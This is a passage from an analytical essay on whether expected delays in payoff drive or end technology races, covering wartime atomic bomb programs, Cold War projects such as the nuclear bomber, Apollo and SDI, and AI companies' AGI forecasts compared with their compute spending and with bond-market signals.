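Compton's committee then forecast, in its third report of November 6, 1941, that bombs would be available in significant quantity within three or four years if the country made every possible effort. Speer remembered hearing the same interval in 1942. That put the American date between late 1944 and late 1945, and the German one about a year later. A year's difference seems too small to explain by itself why the United States went ahead and Germany did not.

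The Americans had more money and no enemy army near their factories. They also made the opposite assumption about their rival. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the American project from 1942, later said they had to assume Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the full support of the state. Army Ordnance could take reassurance from a long forecast because it thought the forecast applied to both sides, but a long forecast is alarming if the enemy may have started two years earlier.

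In Japan, a group of physicists led by Yoshio Nishina studied for the navy, from July 1942 to March 1943, whether an atomic bomb could be built. By the usual account, which relies largely on participants' recollections, they concluded that a bomb was possible but would take Japan about ten years, and that neither Germany nor the United States was likely to finish one during the war. The navy moved its effort to radar, but the army kept funding a small uranium project under Nishina, and the navy later supported another in Kyoto.

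| Who asked, and when | Forecast | Within the expected war? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, July 1941 | Material for a first bomb by the end of 1943 | Yes | Recommendation to make every effort |
| United States, November 1941 | Three or four years | Uncertain, as it had not yet entered the war | Full-scale program |
| German army, winter 1941–42 | No date, but not during the war | No | Transfer to a civilian body |
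| Speer, 1942 | Three or four years | No | Laboratory research |
| Japanese navy, March 1943 | About ten years | No | Radar, with small uranium projects |

The pattern fits the likelihood version of the timing claim, but it also fits the view that beliefs about how hard the bomb was to build explain most of what happened. People who thought it was very hard expected it late, doubted that it would succeed and did not fear that an enemy would have it soon. Anyone who came to think it was easier had reason to change all three beliefs at once. With only a few countries to compare, nobody can work out how much each belief mattered.

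### The Americans continue without a German rival

The American project is a better test because the German threat disappeared before the work was finished. The physicist Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific side of an American intelligence mission in Europe, concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and was unlikely to get one in a reasonable time. The Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* dates his conclusion to November 1944. Germany surrendered six months later, and the project did not slow down.

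An earlier hint came from Peierls, who went through German scientific journals in the first years of the war and found no sign of a large program. The abstract *Did the Allies Know in 1942 About Nazi Germany's Poor Prospects* discusses a claim that Paul Rosbaud, a British spy, reported in 1942 that Germany had given up on a bomb, but calls the evidence thin. Intelligence officers could not safely rely on such signs because, as Popp and colleagues note, a publication could always be deliberately misleading.

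If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the Americans should have slowed down by early 1945. Much of the work was unfinished in November 1944. Only one of the three plutonium reactors had started up, and one of the main uranium plants at Oak Ridge did not receive its first gas until January.

The war with Japan offers one explanation. At the end of December 1944, Groves expected the first uranium bomb around August 1, 1945 (*Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*). At the time, Allied planners assumed that Japan would fight for 18 months after Germany's defeat. The bomb would therefore come too late for the war with Germany but probably be ready before the war with Japan ended. The historian Alex Wellerstein, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, describes a gradual shift in the project's purpose from deterring Germany to a first strike on Japan.

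The Americans may also have continued because they had already spent so much. Popp and colleagues write that by 1944 the project had so much momentum that stopping was out of the question. Such momentum can come from reluctance to admit waste, but continuing also made economic sense. In a race, a firm that has already paid a large start-up cost needs to compare only the remaining costs with the prize. With the plants mostly built and a bomb less than a year away, even an impatient government would have had good reason to finish.

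Neither explanation accounts for what happened after Japan announced its surrender on August 15. By then Oak Ridge had produced about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium for bombs. It produced another 165 kilograms by the end of the year, and the plutonium works reached a capacity of one bomb about every ten days. Running the plants for a few more months may have been easier than closing them. But the United States was also stockpiling weapons although it had no major war to fight, much as the MAUD Committee had foreseen.

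### The Soviet Union starts when the war is over

The Soviet Union had run a small atomic program since 1943, with help from spies in the American one, but it gave the bomb top priority only after Hiroshima. On August 20, 1945, Stalin's government set up a special committee under Lavrentiy Beria, the former head of the secret police, with authority over the whole effort. By then Japan had announced that it would surrender, and Germany had been out of the war for three months.

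Soviet leaders could not have expected a quick result, because the Americans had needed three years with a much richer economy and no war damage at home. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the decision.

This rules out the view that states build such weapons only if they expect them before the current war ends. It does not refute the necessity version of the timing claim in general, because a state may care about a much longer period. With a discount rate of 10 percent, even the modest prize in the earlier example with a known date was worth waiting 12.5 years for. The Soviet Union may have cared about the time before the *next* war, but we would be choosing that period after the fact.

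Fear of a rival explains the Soviet decision more directly. Walker finds it hard to imagine the Soviet Union making a comparable effort without the American project and the attacks on Japan. He finds it similarly hard to imagine the American project without credible reports of the German one. If he is right, reports of a German program that hardly existed led to the American bomb, which in turn led to the Soviet one.

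Hiroshima revealed a rival's lead, but it also proved that a bomb would work. That proof raised the expected return on Soviet spending and probably led Soviet leaders to think they could have a bomb sooner. The threat and the prospects for a Soviet bomb changed in the same week, so the timing of the Soviet decision cannot separate their effects. The timing does rule out the end of the war as the deadline for the Soviet effort.

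Germany and the Soviet Union may have treated the end of the war so differently because they expected different things to follow it. A German government that lost would not exist to use a bomb in 1946, so the project had little value unless it finished before the war ended, and every worker assigned to it in 1942 was one fewer making tanks or ammunition. The Soviet government had survived the war and now faced a rival that already had the bomb, so a bomb of its own would still be useful after four years of work.

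## Were other technology programs cancelled because the payoff moved too far away?

Even in peacetime, with no approaching surrender to set a deadline, governments have ended large programs on the grounds that success was too far away. Whether that was the real reason depends on what else had changed by then, such as what the rival was doing and whether a better alternative had appeared.

### A bomber that kept receding

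From 1946 the United States tried to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could fly almost any distance without refueling. A 1963 audit by GAO, which reviews federal spending for Congress, puts the total cost at $1.04 billion. After 15 years, nobody had built a prototype or flown any airplane on nuclear power.

| When officials gave the date | Expected in service | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| December 1953 | 1960 at the earliest | 6 years or more |
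| March 1955 | 1963 | 8 years |
| April 1957 | 1966 to 1969 | 9 to 12 years |
| July 1959 | About 1970 at the earliest | 11 years or more |

The target date slipped by ten years in less than six years, but the program survived. Late in 1956, after a senior defense official said the chance of reaching the required performance on time was "almost nil", the government cancelled the planned bomber but kept the reactor research. Within months, the Air Force had a new target date.

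In July 1959, the office of Herbert York, the Pentagon's research director, concluded that no reasonable program could produce a dependable aircraft before about 1970. Nobody could foresee the military situation at that date, so nobody could describe in any detail what the aircraft would be for or, York's office added, prove that it would be useless. Even a government willing to wait would have reason to hesitate under that uncertainty.

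The delay alone would not have lowered the aircraft's value much. At a 10 percent discount rate, waiting eleven years instead of eight lowers the present value of a prize by about a quarter. Doubts about the aircraft's usefulness were more damaging. In 1959 the Joint Chiefs of Staff said they could not establish a military requirement for it, and the deputy defense secretary told Congress that it would not be much better than an aircraft burning ordinary fuel.

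Rivalry with the Soviet Union did little to speed work on the nuclear airplane. After the Soviets launched the first satellite in October 1957, a congressional subcommittee urged President Eisenhower to support the program. General Electric, which was building one of the engines, studied a design published in a Soviet book and found it realistic, but saw no evidence that anyone was developing it. Eisenhower turned down an early demonstration flight because it would take effort away from making a useful aircraft.

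Kennedy (1961) ended the program two months after taking office, in his *Special Message to the Congress on the Defense Budget*. He called the possibility of a militarily useful aircraft in the foreseeable future "still very remote" and said that even a first experimental flight would cost at least another $1 billion. This looks like strong support for the timing claim, because a president publicly gave the remoteness of the payoff as his reason when he cancelled the program.

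But in the same message Kennedy cut weapons that were ready or nearly ready. He retired the Snark, a long-range missile already in service, and dropped two squadrons of Titan missiles due in 1964. He also reduced the B-70, a supersonic bomber that would not be available in numbers until well after 1965, to a few prototypes. Two newer missiles, Polaris and Minuteman, were expected to do the job of all three better or more cheaply. Polaris was hidden in submarines and Minuteman was kept in hardened sites, so both could survive a surprise attack.

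The B-70 bomber was also years away, but Kennedy kept it as an option in case the missiles performed worse than expected. Finishing its prototypes would cost about $500 million more, half of what the nuclear aircraft still needed to make its first flight. The B-70 also didn't depend on a reactor that nobody had yet built.

Supporters of the nuclear aircraft thought it was closer than Kennedy did. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Proving the Principle*, they said that reactor experiments were about to produce significant progress, but the new president listened to the doubters. Kennedy also wanted money for conventional forces, which Eisenhower had cut.

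So the distance to the payoff did matter, but mainly because the missiles would be ready first. An alternative technology can leave a late weapon with little use, just as the end of a war can. A bomber arriving in 1963 might have had several years of use before missiles took over its mission, but one arriving in 1970 probably would not.

### A goal far enough away to win

Two months after cancelling the nuclear aircraft program, Kennedy asked Congress to fund a crewed Moon landing, which was at least six years away and would cost far more.

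The historian John Logsdon, in *Project Apollo*, describes a NASA plan from December 1959 that put a Moon landing "beyond 1970". A panel of scientists estimated that a landing would cost $26 billion to $38 billion, on top of $8 billion for the first stages of Apollo, NASA's advanced spacecraft program. Eisenhower replied that he "was not about to hock his jewels" for it. Kennedy was not eager at first either. On March 22, 1961, he declined to restore money for the Apollo spacecraft, though he approved $114 million for rockets.

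Three weeks later, the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person to orbit the Earth. Within a week, an American-backed invasion of Cuba failed at the Bay of Pigs. On April 20, Kennedy asked Lyndon Johnson in *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961) whether there was any space program "which promises dramatic results in which we could win".

The expected date of a landing had hardly moved in the meantime. In February, a NASA working group had said that a landing was possible between 1968 and 1971 without any technical breakthrough. In April, NASA said 1967 was possible if the country made a determined effort. News about the rival changed Kennedy's mind, as one would expect of an actor driven by fear of a competitor. The earlier date was as much a result of the decision to race as a cause of it.

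Johnson consulted Wernher von Braun, who had led the German V-2 program and now built rockets for NASA. His reply, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (von Braun, 1961), compared the two sides' prospects for several goals.

| Goal | Soviet Union could do it | United States could do it | American chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | 1961 | 1964 | Not good |
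| Radio station on the Moon | At any time | Early 1962 | "Sporting" |
| Crew around the Moon | 1962 or 1963, with one person and less safety | 1965 or 1966, with three people | "Sporting" |
| Crew on the Moon and back | No date given | 1967 or 1968 | "Excellent" |

A Moon landing, the most distant goal, offered the United States the best odds because the Soviet lead was in existing rockets. A landing needed a rocket about ten times as powerful, which the United States did not have and the Soviet Union probably did not have either, so both sides would have to start almost from the beginning.

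The side that is behind may also work faster, in which case it needs enough time to catch up. Suppose it is three years of work behind, measured at the leader's pace, but works one and a half times as fast. If the leader needs T years to reach a goal, the follower needs (T + 3)/1.5 years, which is less than T only when T is more than six. The follower therefore wins the race only if the leader is more than six years from the goal.

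Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, wrote in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator of the National Aeronautics and Space Administration* that the United States had been trying to do in less than three years what the Soviets had worked on for seven. He thought American industry might be able to overtake the Soviets on a moon landing, where they probably had no great head start.

This reverses the usual prediction for the side that is behind. Suppose a race ending in two years offers a 10 percent chance of winning, and one ending in seven years offers 70 percent. If the prizes are equal and the discount rate is 10 percent, the chance to win the later race is worth more than four times as much today, because the better odds outweigh the longer wait.

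A trip to Mars would have given American engineers even longer to catch up, so Kennedy wasn't necessarily looking for the most distant prize. Johnson (1961), in *Evaluation of Space Program*, presented a moon landing in 1966 or 1967 as the first dramatic project in which the United States could beat the Soviets. Dwayne Day and Asif Siddiqi similarly judge in *Moon in the Crosshairs* that Kennedy picked a goal big enough to dispel the impression of American weakness, yet far enough off for the United States to win. Kennedy then promised a landing before the end of the decade.

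The Moon race also offers a rare glimpse of what an actor might have done with less competition. NASA's existing plan, as Dryden described it, put the landing between 1970 and 1975 and would cost $22.3 billion through 1970. The accelerated plan would cost $33.7 billion over the same years and aimed for 1967. By Dryden's account, most of the difference came from paying for the program in a shorter time, so the race changed when the money was due more than how much the landing would cost in total. (The slower plan is not a perfect baseline, because the Soviets were already competing when NASA drew it up and Eisenhower had never approved the landing.)

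Congress quickly agreed. Its first additions brought NASA's budget for fiscal 1962 to 89 percent above the previous year's. In January 1962, Kennedy asked for $5.5 billion for space in fiscal 1963, about three times the 1961 figure.

The United States pursued the Moon landing for prestige rather than a decisive advantage. In the recommendation that Kennedy accepted, the heads of NASA and the Defense Department described it as a project for national prestige, and part of "the battle along the fluid front of the cold war". Prestige depends on a visible rival and a finish line that everyone recognizes. A government seeking military dominance might not be free to pick a finish line that suits it, since its rival can use whatever weapon it completes first.

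### The Soviet program that outlived the race

The United States began the Moon race without knowing whether the Soviets were also heading there. Day and Siddiqi point out that the CIA told Kennedy's advisers it did not know.

Siddiqi (2004), in *A secret uncovered*, used a declassified decree to show that the Soviet government did not commit itself to a Moon landing until August 3, 1964. Soviet leaders had not taken the American promise to land on the Moon seriously at first, and they had more pressing uses for the money, including catching up in nuclear weapons. News reports that NASA was serious helped to change their minds. The Soviet Union therefore entered the race in response to its rival, three years after the American promise.

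The Soviet decree called for a Moon landing in 1967 or 1968. That allowed three to four years for work that Kennedy had given more than eight. Siddiqi thinks the American deadline influenced the Soviet one. The engineers also had reasons to promise early dates. In a letter quoted in a NASA history, the chief designer, Sergei Korolev, proposed a landing in 1968 and asked the government to end a competing designer's rocket project. According to the history, Korolev may have been partly protecting a monopoly on crewed spaceflight, so the date is doubtful evidence of what he expected.

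The Soviet N-1 moon rocket was due to fly in 1965 but first flew in 1969, the year the Americans landed on the moon. All four launches failed, the last in 1972, and the government cancelled the project in 1974, six years after the project's own deadline and five years after the American landing. In an interview published by the Federation of American Scientists, an analyst said Soviet lunar spending rose until 1963 or 1964, stayed almost flat until about 1970, then rose by another 600 million rubles before it began to fall.

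The Soviets kept developing the N-1 Moon rocket after the American landing in July 1969, when they could no longer be first, partly because the rocket had other uses. Korolev had originally planned it to carry large space stations, military satellites and crews bound for Mars, and some of those payoffs were still available after the Soviets lost the race to the Moon.

The N-1 program ended with a change of management. In 1974 Valentin Glushko, who had fallen out with Korolev years earlier over the rocket's design, took charge of the organization that built it. According to RussianSpaceWeb, Glushko's own plans did not include the N-1. Everything designed to fly on it would have to wait at least eight more years for a new rocket. In this case the cancellation delayed the payoff, rather than resulting from a delay.

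According to Smithsonian Magazine, the program's late start was perhaps less important than its chaotic management, in contrast to the single agency that ran Apollo.

### A shield that might take decades

President Ronald Reagan started the Strategic Defense Initiative with a speech on March 23, 1983, calling for a defense that would make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". He warned that the task would probably take decades and that scientists might not finish it before the end of the century. He could be president only until January 1989, so he could not expect the shield to be in service before he left office.

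Congress still raised the program's funding from about $1.4 billion in fiscal 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988. If the window was a president's time in office, this is a clear exception to the necessity version of the timing claim. The program was also fairly cheap for Reagan, because research came first and later presidents would have to pay the far larger bill for deployment.

The Soviet Union had a limited working missile defense around Moscow, and it treated the American project as a threat long before the United States had anything to deploy. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev offered deep cuts in nuclear weapons if the United States would confine its research to the laboratory for ten years. Reagan refused. Neither leader expected a complete shield within those ten years, but both thought the right to keep working on one mattered a great deal.

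In 1987 the American Physical Society judged that researchers would need a decade or more just to learn whether lasers and particle beams, the most ambitious part of the plan, could work as weapons. The program continued, but its managers put more emphasis on interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them, which they hoped to have much sooner. Funding stayed near $3.6 billion a year for the rest of the decade. As with the nuclear bomber in 1956, the longer timeline changed what the program worked on but left most of its budget in place.

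The larger change followed the end of the Cold War. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush dropped the goal of stopping a massive Soviet attack and asked for protection against a small number of missiles. In May 1993 Les Aspin, the new defense secretary, announced the end of the "Star Wars era", using the program's nickname. By then the United States had spent roughly $30 billion on it. Aspin cited the collapse of the Soviet Union and redirected the work toward defense against shorter-range missiles of the kind Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The original shield was still far off, as it had been in 1983, but the opponent it was meant to stop no longer existed.

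### Two ten-year plans for intelligent machines

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began a ten-year project to build "Fifth Generation" computers. The computers were meant to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and, the project's planners hoped, converse in ordinary language. Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake the United States in computing as it had in cars and consumer electronics.

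DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, answered in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, also a ten-year plan. It promised a self-driving vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. DARPA's leaders cited the Japanese threat when they asked Congress for money, although they also had their own reasons for wanting a large computing program. The agency spent about $1 billion over the decade, and Japan spent about $400 million on its program.

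A ten-year wait therefore did not deter either government. But the sums were modest, and both projects were expected to produce useful results along the way, such as faster chips and better software. Those results would have justified some of the spending even if no one ever built intelligent machines.

In 1987 a new head took over DARPA's computing office and doubted that existing AI methods could lead much further. The office cut AI research sharply. Over the next few years, the agency moved money toward machines with many processors working in parallel, where progress was faster and easier to measure. The self-driving vehicle lost support before it could do what the plan had promised.

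Of the four cases, this one best supports the timing claim. The rival Japanese project still had five years to run, so relief about Japan is unlikely to have caused the cuts. DARPA also still had money for computing, but its view of how far AI could go had changed, and it moved its money to something with a nearer payoff. Even in this case, though, the new view came with a new official, and the doubt was as much about whether the methods would ever work as about when.

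Japan did not cancel its project. The main phase ended in 1992, roughly on schedule, but ordinary commercial computers had largely overtaken the specialized machines it produced. The ministry then offered the software free to anyone. By that time neither government had much reason to fear the other's intelligent machines, and no new contest began immediately.

### What a cancellation can show

In each case where someone cut a program short, the decision came soon after a change in who was in charge.

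| Program | Wait expected at a key decision | Who cut it | What else had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bomber | 8 years (1955) | A president two months in office | Better missiles |
| Soviet Moon landing | 3 to 4 years (1964) | A new head of the design organization | The race was lost and the rocket had failed four times |
| Strategic Defense Initiative | 17 years or more (1983) | A defense secretary less than four months in office | The rival had collapsed |
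| DARPA's AI research | About 10 years (1983) | A new head of the computing office | Parallel computing looked more promising |

A newcomer can cancel a program more easily than someone who has defended it for years, because the newcomer can compare the remaining cost with the payoff without having to admit a mistake. The payoff had often been distant for years before the newcomer arrived. A long wait may make a program vulnerable, but it can't by itself explain why the program was cut when it was.

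The official reason is weak evidence too, because a distant payoff is convenient to blame. Kennedy could say that the nuclear aircraft was a long way off without telling the Air Force that its bombers mattered less than they used to. The other programs an official cut on the same day offer a good check. If all of them were distant, distance was probably the reason, but Kennedy cut near and distant programs together.

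Cancelled programs alone also can't show whether delay makes cancellation more likely, because large technical projects nearly always run late. Suppose a government starts 100 programs and cancels 20, 18 of which had fallen behind schedule. If 90 of the original 100 fell behind, the government cancelled 20 percent of the late programs (18 of 90) and 20 percent of the punctual ones (2 of 10), so delay made no difference. If only 40 fell behind, it cancelled 45 percent of the late programs (18 of 40) and about 3 percent of the rest (2 of 60), so late programs were much more likely to be cancelled.

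A fair count therefore has to include programs that continued despite delays. The nuclear bomber was one for most of its life, as was the N-1 from 1968 to 1974. A longer-lived example is ITER, an experimental fusion reactor that seven partners, including the United States, China, Russia and the European Union, are building in France. When the partners signed the agreement in 2006, they expected the machine to start up in 2016. A plan announced in 2024 moved the start of research to 2034 and the most important experiments to 2039. The start was still ten years away, as it had been in 2006, but no partner had left.

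ITER may have lasted partly because its partners are not racing each other. They will all share the results, so a delay makes each of them wait but doesn't put any of them behind the others. In a race, a program that slips by ten years may lose to a rival that stays on schedule, so its managers have a reason to quit that ITER's partners don't.

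## Do AI companies spend in line with their own forecasts?

Leaders of AI companies often say publicly when they expect AGI, and publicly traded companies have to publish their accounts, so anyone can compare their forecasts with their spending. If the intensity version of the timing claim is right, companies that expect AGI sooner should spend more for their size. To some extent they do, but one of the leaders with the shortest forecasts deliberately bought less computing power than that forecast seems to justify.

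### Why Anthropic did not buy more

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in a February 2026 interview (*Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*) that he was at least 90 percent sure a "country of geniuses in a data center" would exist within ten years. He meant AI with the intellect of Nobel laureates that can do any work a person does on a computer. He also had a hunch, at roughly even odds, that it would take only one to three years. Patel asked why a company that believed this was not buying all the computing power ("compute") it could get, since such an AI would be worth trillions of dollars.

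Amodei replied that he was much less sure when the revenue would arrive than when the technology would. Even if AI could design a cure for every disease, somebody would still have to test the drugs, make them and get them approved. He thought the trillions in revenue might come a year or two after the technology, or conceivably five.

AI companies have to order compute before they know what their revenue will be, because a data center takes one to two years to build and reserve. Early in 2026, Anthropic was therefore deciding how much compute it would have in 2027. Its revenue was running at about $10 billion a year and had grown roughly tenfold in each of the previous three years. Two more years of that growth would bring it to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Anthropic could have ordered $1 trillion a year of compute to match, which Amodei counted as a $5 trillion commitment because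 it would last five years. But he said that if revenue then reached only $800 billion a year, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

| How revenue grows from $10 billion | Yearly revenue at the end of 2027 | Gap on a $1 trillion bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold a year | $1 trillion | None |
| About ninefold a year | $800 billion | $200 billion |
| Fivefold a year | $250 billion | $750 billion |
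| Tenfold, but a year late | $100 billion | $900 billion |

Anthropic could not have covered these gaps for long. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), it held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments after raising $65 billion in May. Counting from the day the bills fell due, that would cover the $200 billion gap for about seven months and the $750 billion gap for about two months.

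Bankruptcy also matters more to a company that is already worth a lot. Tully reports that Anthropic earned about two dollars of revenue for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose an extra $700 billion of compute has an even chance of bringing in $1.4 trillion, and otherwise brings in nothing and ruins the company. Shareholders gain $700 billion if the bet succeeds and lose only what the company would have been worth without it if it fails, because creditors bear the remaining losses. The bet is therefore good for shareholders only if the company would be worth less than $700 billion without it. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a value of $1.5 trillion, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83*. A company worth that much can expect the payoff soon and still refuse to risk bankruptcy by betting on when it will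 arrive.

The calculation leaves out rivals. When Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year was much better than buying $300 billion, Patel said yes, if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed there was some gain, but said the competitor might go bankrupt first.

### Would a ten-year forecast look any different?

Patel found the caution sensible but thought it suited a different forecast from Amodei's. He said Amodei's plans were compatible with the view that AI is ten years away from generating trillions of dollars.

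Amodei denied holding that view and found it hard to see how the industry could fail to reach trillions in revenue before 2030. He also estimated that the industry as a whole would add 10 to 15 gigawatts of data centers in 2026, and that this amount would about triple each year, reaching roughly 100 gigawatts in 2028 and 300 in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion a year per gigawatt, that comes to at least $1 trillion a year in 2028 and $3 trillion in 2029. So the industry was spending as if the short forecast were right, even if no single company could afford to.

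Later figures support Amodei's caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's prospectus, puts its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or $67 billion a year. That is more than the roughly $42 billion a year that tenfold growth from January would have produced by then. But revenue had grown 45 percent since the previous quarter, or about 4.4-fold a year, and at that pace it would reach about $520 billion a year by the end of 2027. A company that had signed for $1 trillion would face ruin, even though its growth would be among the fastest on record.

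Anthropic has made enormous commitments all the same. By the time it went public, Ortutay reports, it had signed leases and other deals worth $900 billion over the coming years. (Totals from October were lower and depend on what one counts. Tully adds up seven contracts worth $630 billion, 70 percent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, arrives at as much as $750 billion with chip leases included.)

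Only $70 billion of the $900 billion falls due in the first twelve months. If the rest came due evenly over the next four years, Anthropic would owe about $208 billion a year, three times its yearly revenue at the third-quarter rate. Its managers must therefore expect much more growth, but not necessarily a country of geniuses. Someone who thought AI would bring in a few hundred billion dollars a year by 2029 and trillions only in 2036 could have signed the same contracts, so Patel's objection still stands.

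The history of the forecast also suggests that it did not drive the spending. Amodei had already written in 2024 that powerful AI might come in 2026. In November 2025, Anthropic announced $50 billion of infrastructure in the United States (Ma 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). A year later, its commitments of all kinds were many times that. The two totals don't cover the same things, but the growth is too large for that to explain it. Over the same period, the expected date hardly moved, while revenue multiplied.

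### Five companies compared

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft build most of the data centers that AI runs on. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an investor's compilation of company figures, puts their combined capital spending for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion, more than twice the yearly rate that Sarma and colleagues gave. Fitzgerald thinks they will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027.

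OpenAI rents most of its compute and has less revenue to pay for it. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, cites a *Financial Times* report on the company's plans to 2030. OpenAI planned to spend $856 billion on compute and infrastructure, and expected to use up $278 billion more cash than it took in.

Apple, by contrast, could afford to race but has mostly chosen not to. In January 2026, it agreed to build its assistant, Siri, on Google's models.

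| Company | Date given by its leaders | Spending or commitments | Revenue | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | An AI that does research by itself by March 2028 (a goal set in October 2025) | $856 billion planned for 2026 to 2030 | About $36 billion in 2026 | Investors, partners and customers |
| Anthropic | One to three years (February 2026) | $900 billion committed | $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 | Investors and business customers |
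| Google | Five to ten years (2025) | $195–205 billion in 2026 | $403 billion in 2025 | Advertising and cloud services |
| Meta | No year, but superintelligence "in sight" (2025) | $135–145 billion in 2026 | $201 billion in 2025 | Advertising |
| Apple | None widely reported | $13 billion in fiscal 2025 | $416 billion in fiscal 2025 | Phones and other devices |

The companies' spending relative to revenue follows roughly the order that the intensity version implies. Apple spends 3 percent of its revenue on buildings and equipment of every kind. Google's 2026 budget is about half of its 2025 revenue, and Meta's is about 70 percent. OpenAI's plan averages $171 billion a year, nearly five times its current revenue.

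A sample of five companies is too small to establish much, though, and ranking them by age would give a similar order. Young companies in growing markets nearly always spend ahead of their revenue, whatever they are trying to build.

Amazon doesn't fit the pattern well. It has the largest budget, about $220 billion for 2026, but Fitzgerald counted no mentions of superintelligence in its third-quarter earnings call, or in Google's. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, justified the spending by the growth of its cloud business, which he thought could exceed 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028. So the industry's biggest spender apparently doesn't need to forecast a decisive advantage to justify its budget. But renting computers to businesses is not racing in the sense used here, unless Amazon would spend less if it weren't competing with Google and Microsoft.

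On an earnings call in October 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for building early so that the company would be ready if the most optimistic forecasts proved right. He said that if superintelligence took longer, Meta could use the spare compute to improve its advertising and apps, and at worst would pause building until it had grown into its existing capacity. Anthropic has no comparable second business to absorb the loss if it builds too early. Zuckerberg and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both took the possibility of a very early date seriously but drew opposite conclusions about building for it, because being wrong about the date would reduce Meta's profits but could put Anthropic out of business.

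A company's choice of equipment is also evidence of what it expects. Google puts about 65 percent of its technical spending into servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years, and the rest into data centers that last seven to forty years. If AGI is five to ten years away, many of the servers Google bought in 2026 will wear out before AGI arrives or soon after. Google would have to recover their cost mainly from customers in the meantime, or by using them to speed up AGI research.

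OpenAI's revenue plan is harder to reconcile with its leaders' dates. Revenue rises from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, or about 77 percent a year. The 2026 figure is nearly triple the $13 billion that Stan (2026) gives for 2025 in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. So OpenAI expects its growth to slow in the years when, on its own schedule, AI begins to do AI research. The 2030 figure is also less than 1 percent of the wages of all human workers, which Patel puts at about $50 trillion a year. The plan describes an extremely successful software company. OpenAI may have given its partners a conservative figure, or it may expect competition to pass most of the gains on to customers. It may also have left AGI out of its projections.

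### How much should a believer spend?

Judging whether a company spends too little for its forecast requires a benchmark for the right amount. *GATE* (2025), a model of the whole economy built by the research group Epoch AI, can provide one. In the model, spending on chips, data centers and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for better software. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks that people do, which raises output. Part of the extra output then pays for more AI.

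An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest each year to maximize the present value of everyone's consumption. In the basic version of the model, the planner knows exactly how much work a given amount of compute will automate. Epoch also offers a version in which the planner is unsure and learns from results. Epoch expects this uncertainty to reduce investment, since the compute may automate less work than hoped.

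The planner in GATE is a poor model of a chief executive because it counts benefits to everyone, has no rivals and cannot go bankrupt. A real company collects only part of the value it creates, which lowers the amount it should spend, but the risk of losing everything to a competitor can raise that amount.

A calculation much cruder than GATE shows roughly how much each of these differences matters. It assumes that full automation would add $50 trillion a year to output, the same as all wages today. It also assumes that a burst of extra spending now would bring full automation one year closer, and that the discount rate is 10 percent.

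| Worth of the extra spending today | Automation in ten years | Automation in three years |
|---|---|---|
| If it is certain to work and investors get all the gains | $19 trillion | $39 trillion |
| If it has a 20 percent chance of working | $3.9 trillion | $7.8 trillion |
| If investors also keep only a tenth of the gains | $390 billion | $780 billion |

The 20 percent and the tenth are guesses, and together they divide the amount worth spending by fifty, while moving the date from ten years away to three only doubles it. People who agree about the date could therefore reasonably differ by tens of trillions of dollars about the budget. Nor can anyone infer from a budget when its owner expects automation. The four companies' $720 billion to $740 billion would suit someone who expects automation in three years and shares these guesses, or someone who expects it in ten and thinks investors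 will keep a fifth of the gains.

### What bond markets seem to expect

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed looking at interest rates instead of the companies. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, which grew out of their January 2023 essay, they argue that long-term rates would already be high if investors expected AI to transform the world soon.

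People who expect to be much richer in twenty years have less reason to save now, and people who expect to be dead have none. With fewer savers, borrowers must offer more. In the standard formula, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is

r = ρ + θg

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption and θ measures how much they dislike uneven consumption. With ρ at 1 percent, θ at 1 and growth at 2 percent, the rate is 3 percent. If everyone were certain of 30 percent growth, it would be 31 percent. A yearly risk of extinction is simply added to ρ. The attraction of the argument is that good and bad outcomes push rates the same way, so one can test for short timelines without settling whether AI will be safe. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish support the link with data from many countries, in which higher expected growth goes with higher long-term real rates.

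When the essay appeared, thirty-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded about 1.5 percent. The essay concluded that markets did not expect transformative AI within thirty years, and that anyone who disagreed could profit by betting on higher interest rates.

The evidence is strong against the view that investors are confident of AGI soon, but much weaker against the view that they think it quite possible. At the 3 percent rate above, a 10 percent chance that 30 percent growth begins in ten years should raise a thirty-year bond's yield to only about 3.35 percent, because there is still a 90 percent chance that nothing unusual happens. A 10 percent chance of extinction before the bond matures has the same effect. Even a 50 percent chance of the boom raises the yield only to 5.3 percent. Bond yields could therefore easily stay almost unchanged while a company acts on a 10 percent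 chance of a decisive advantage.

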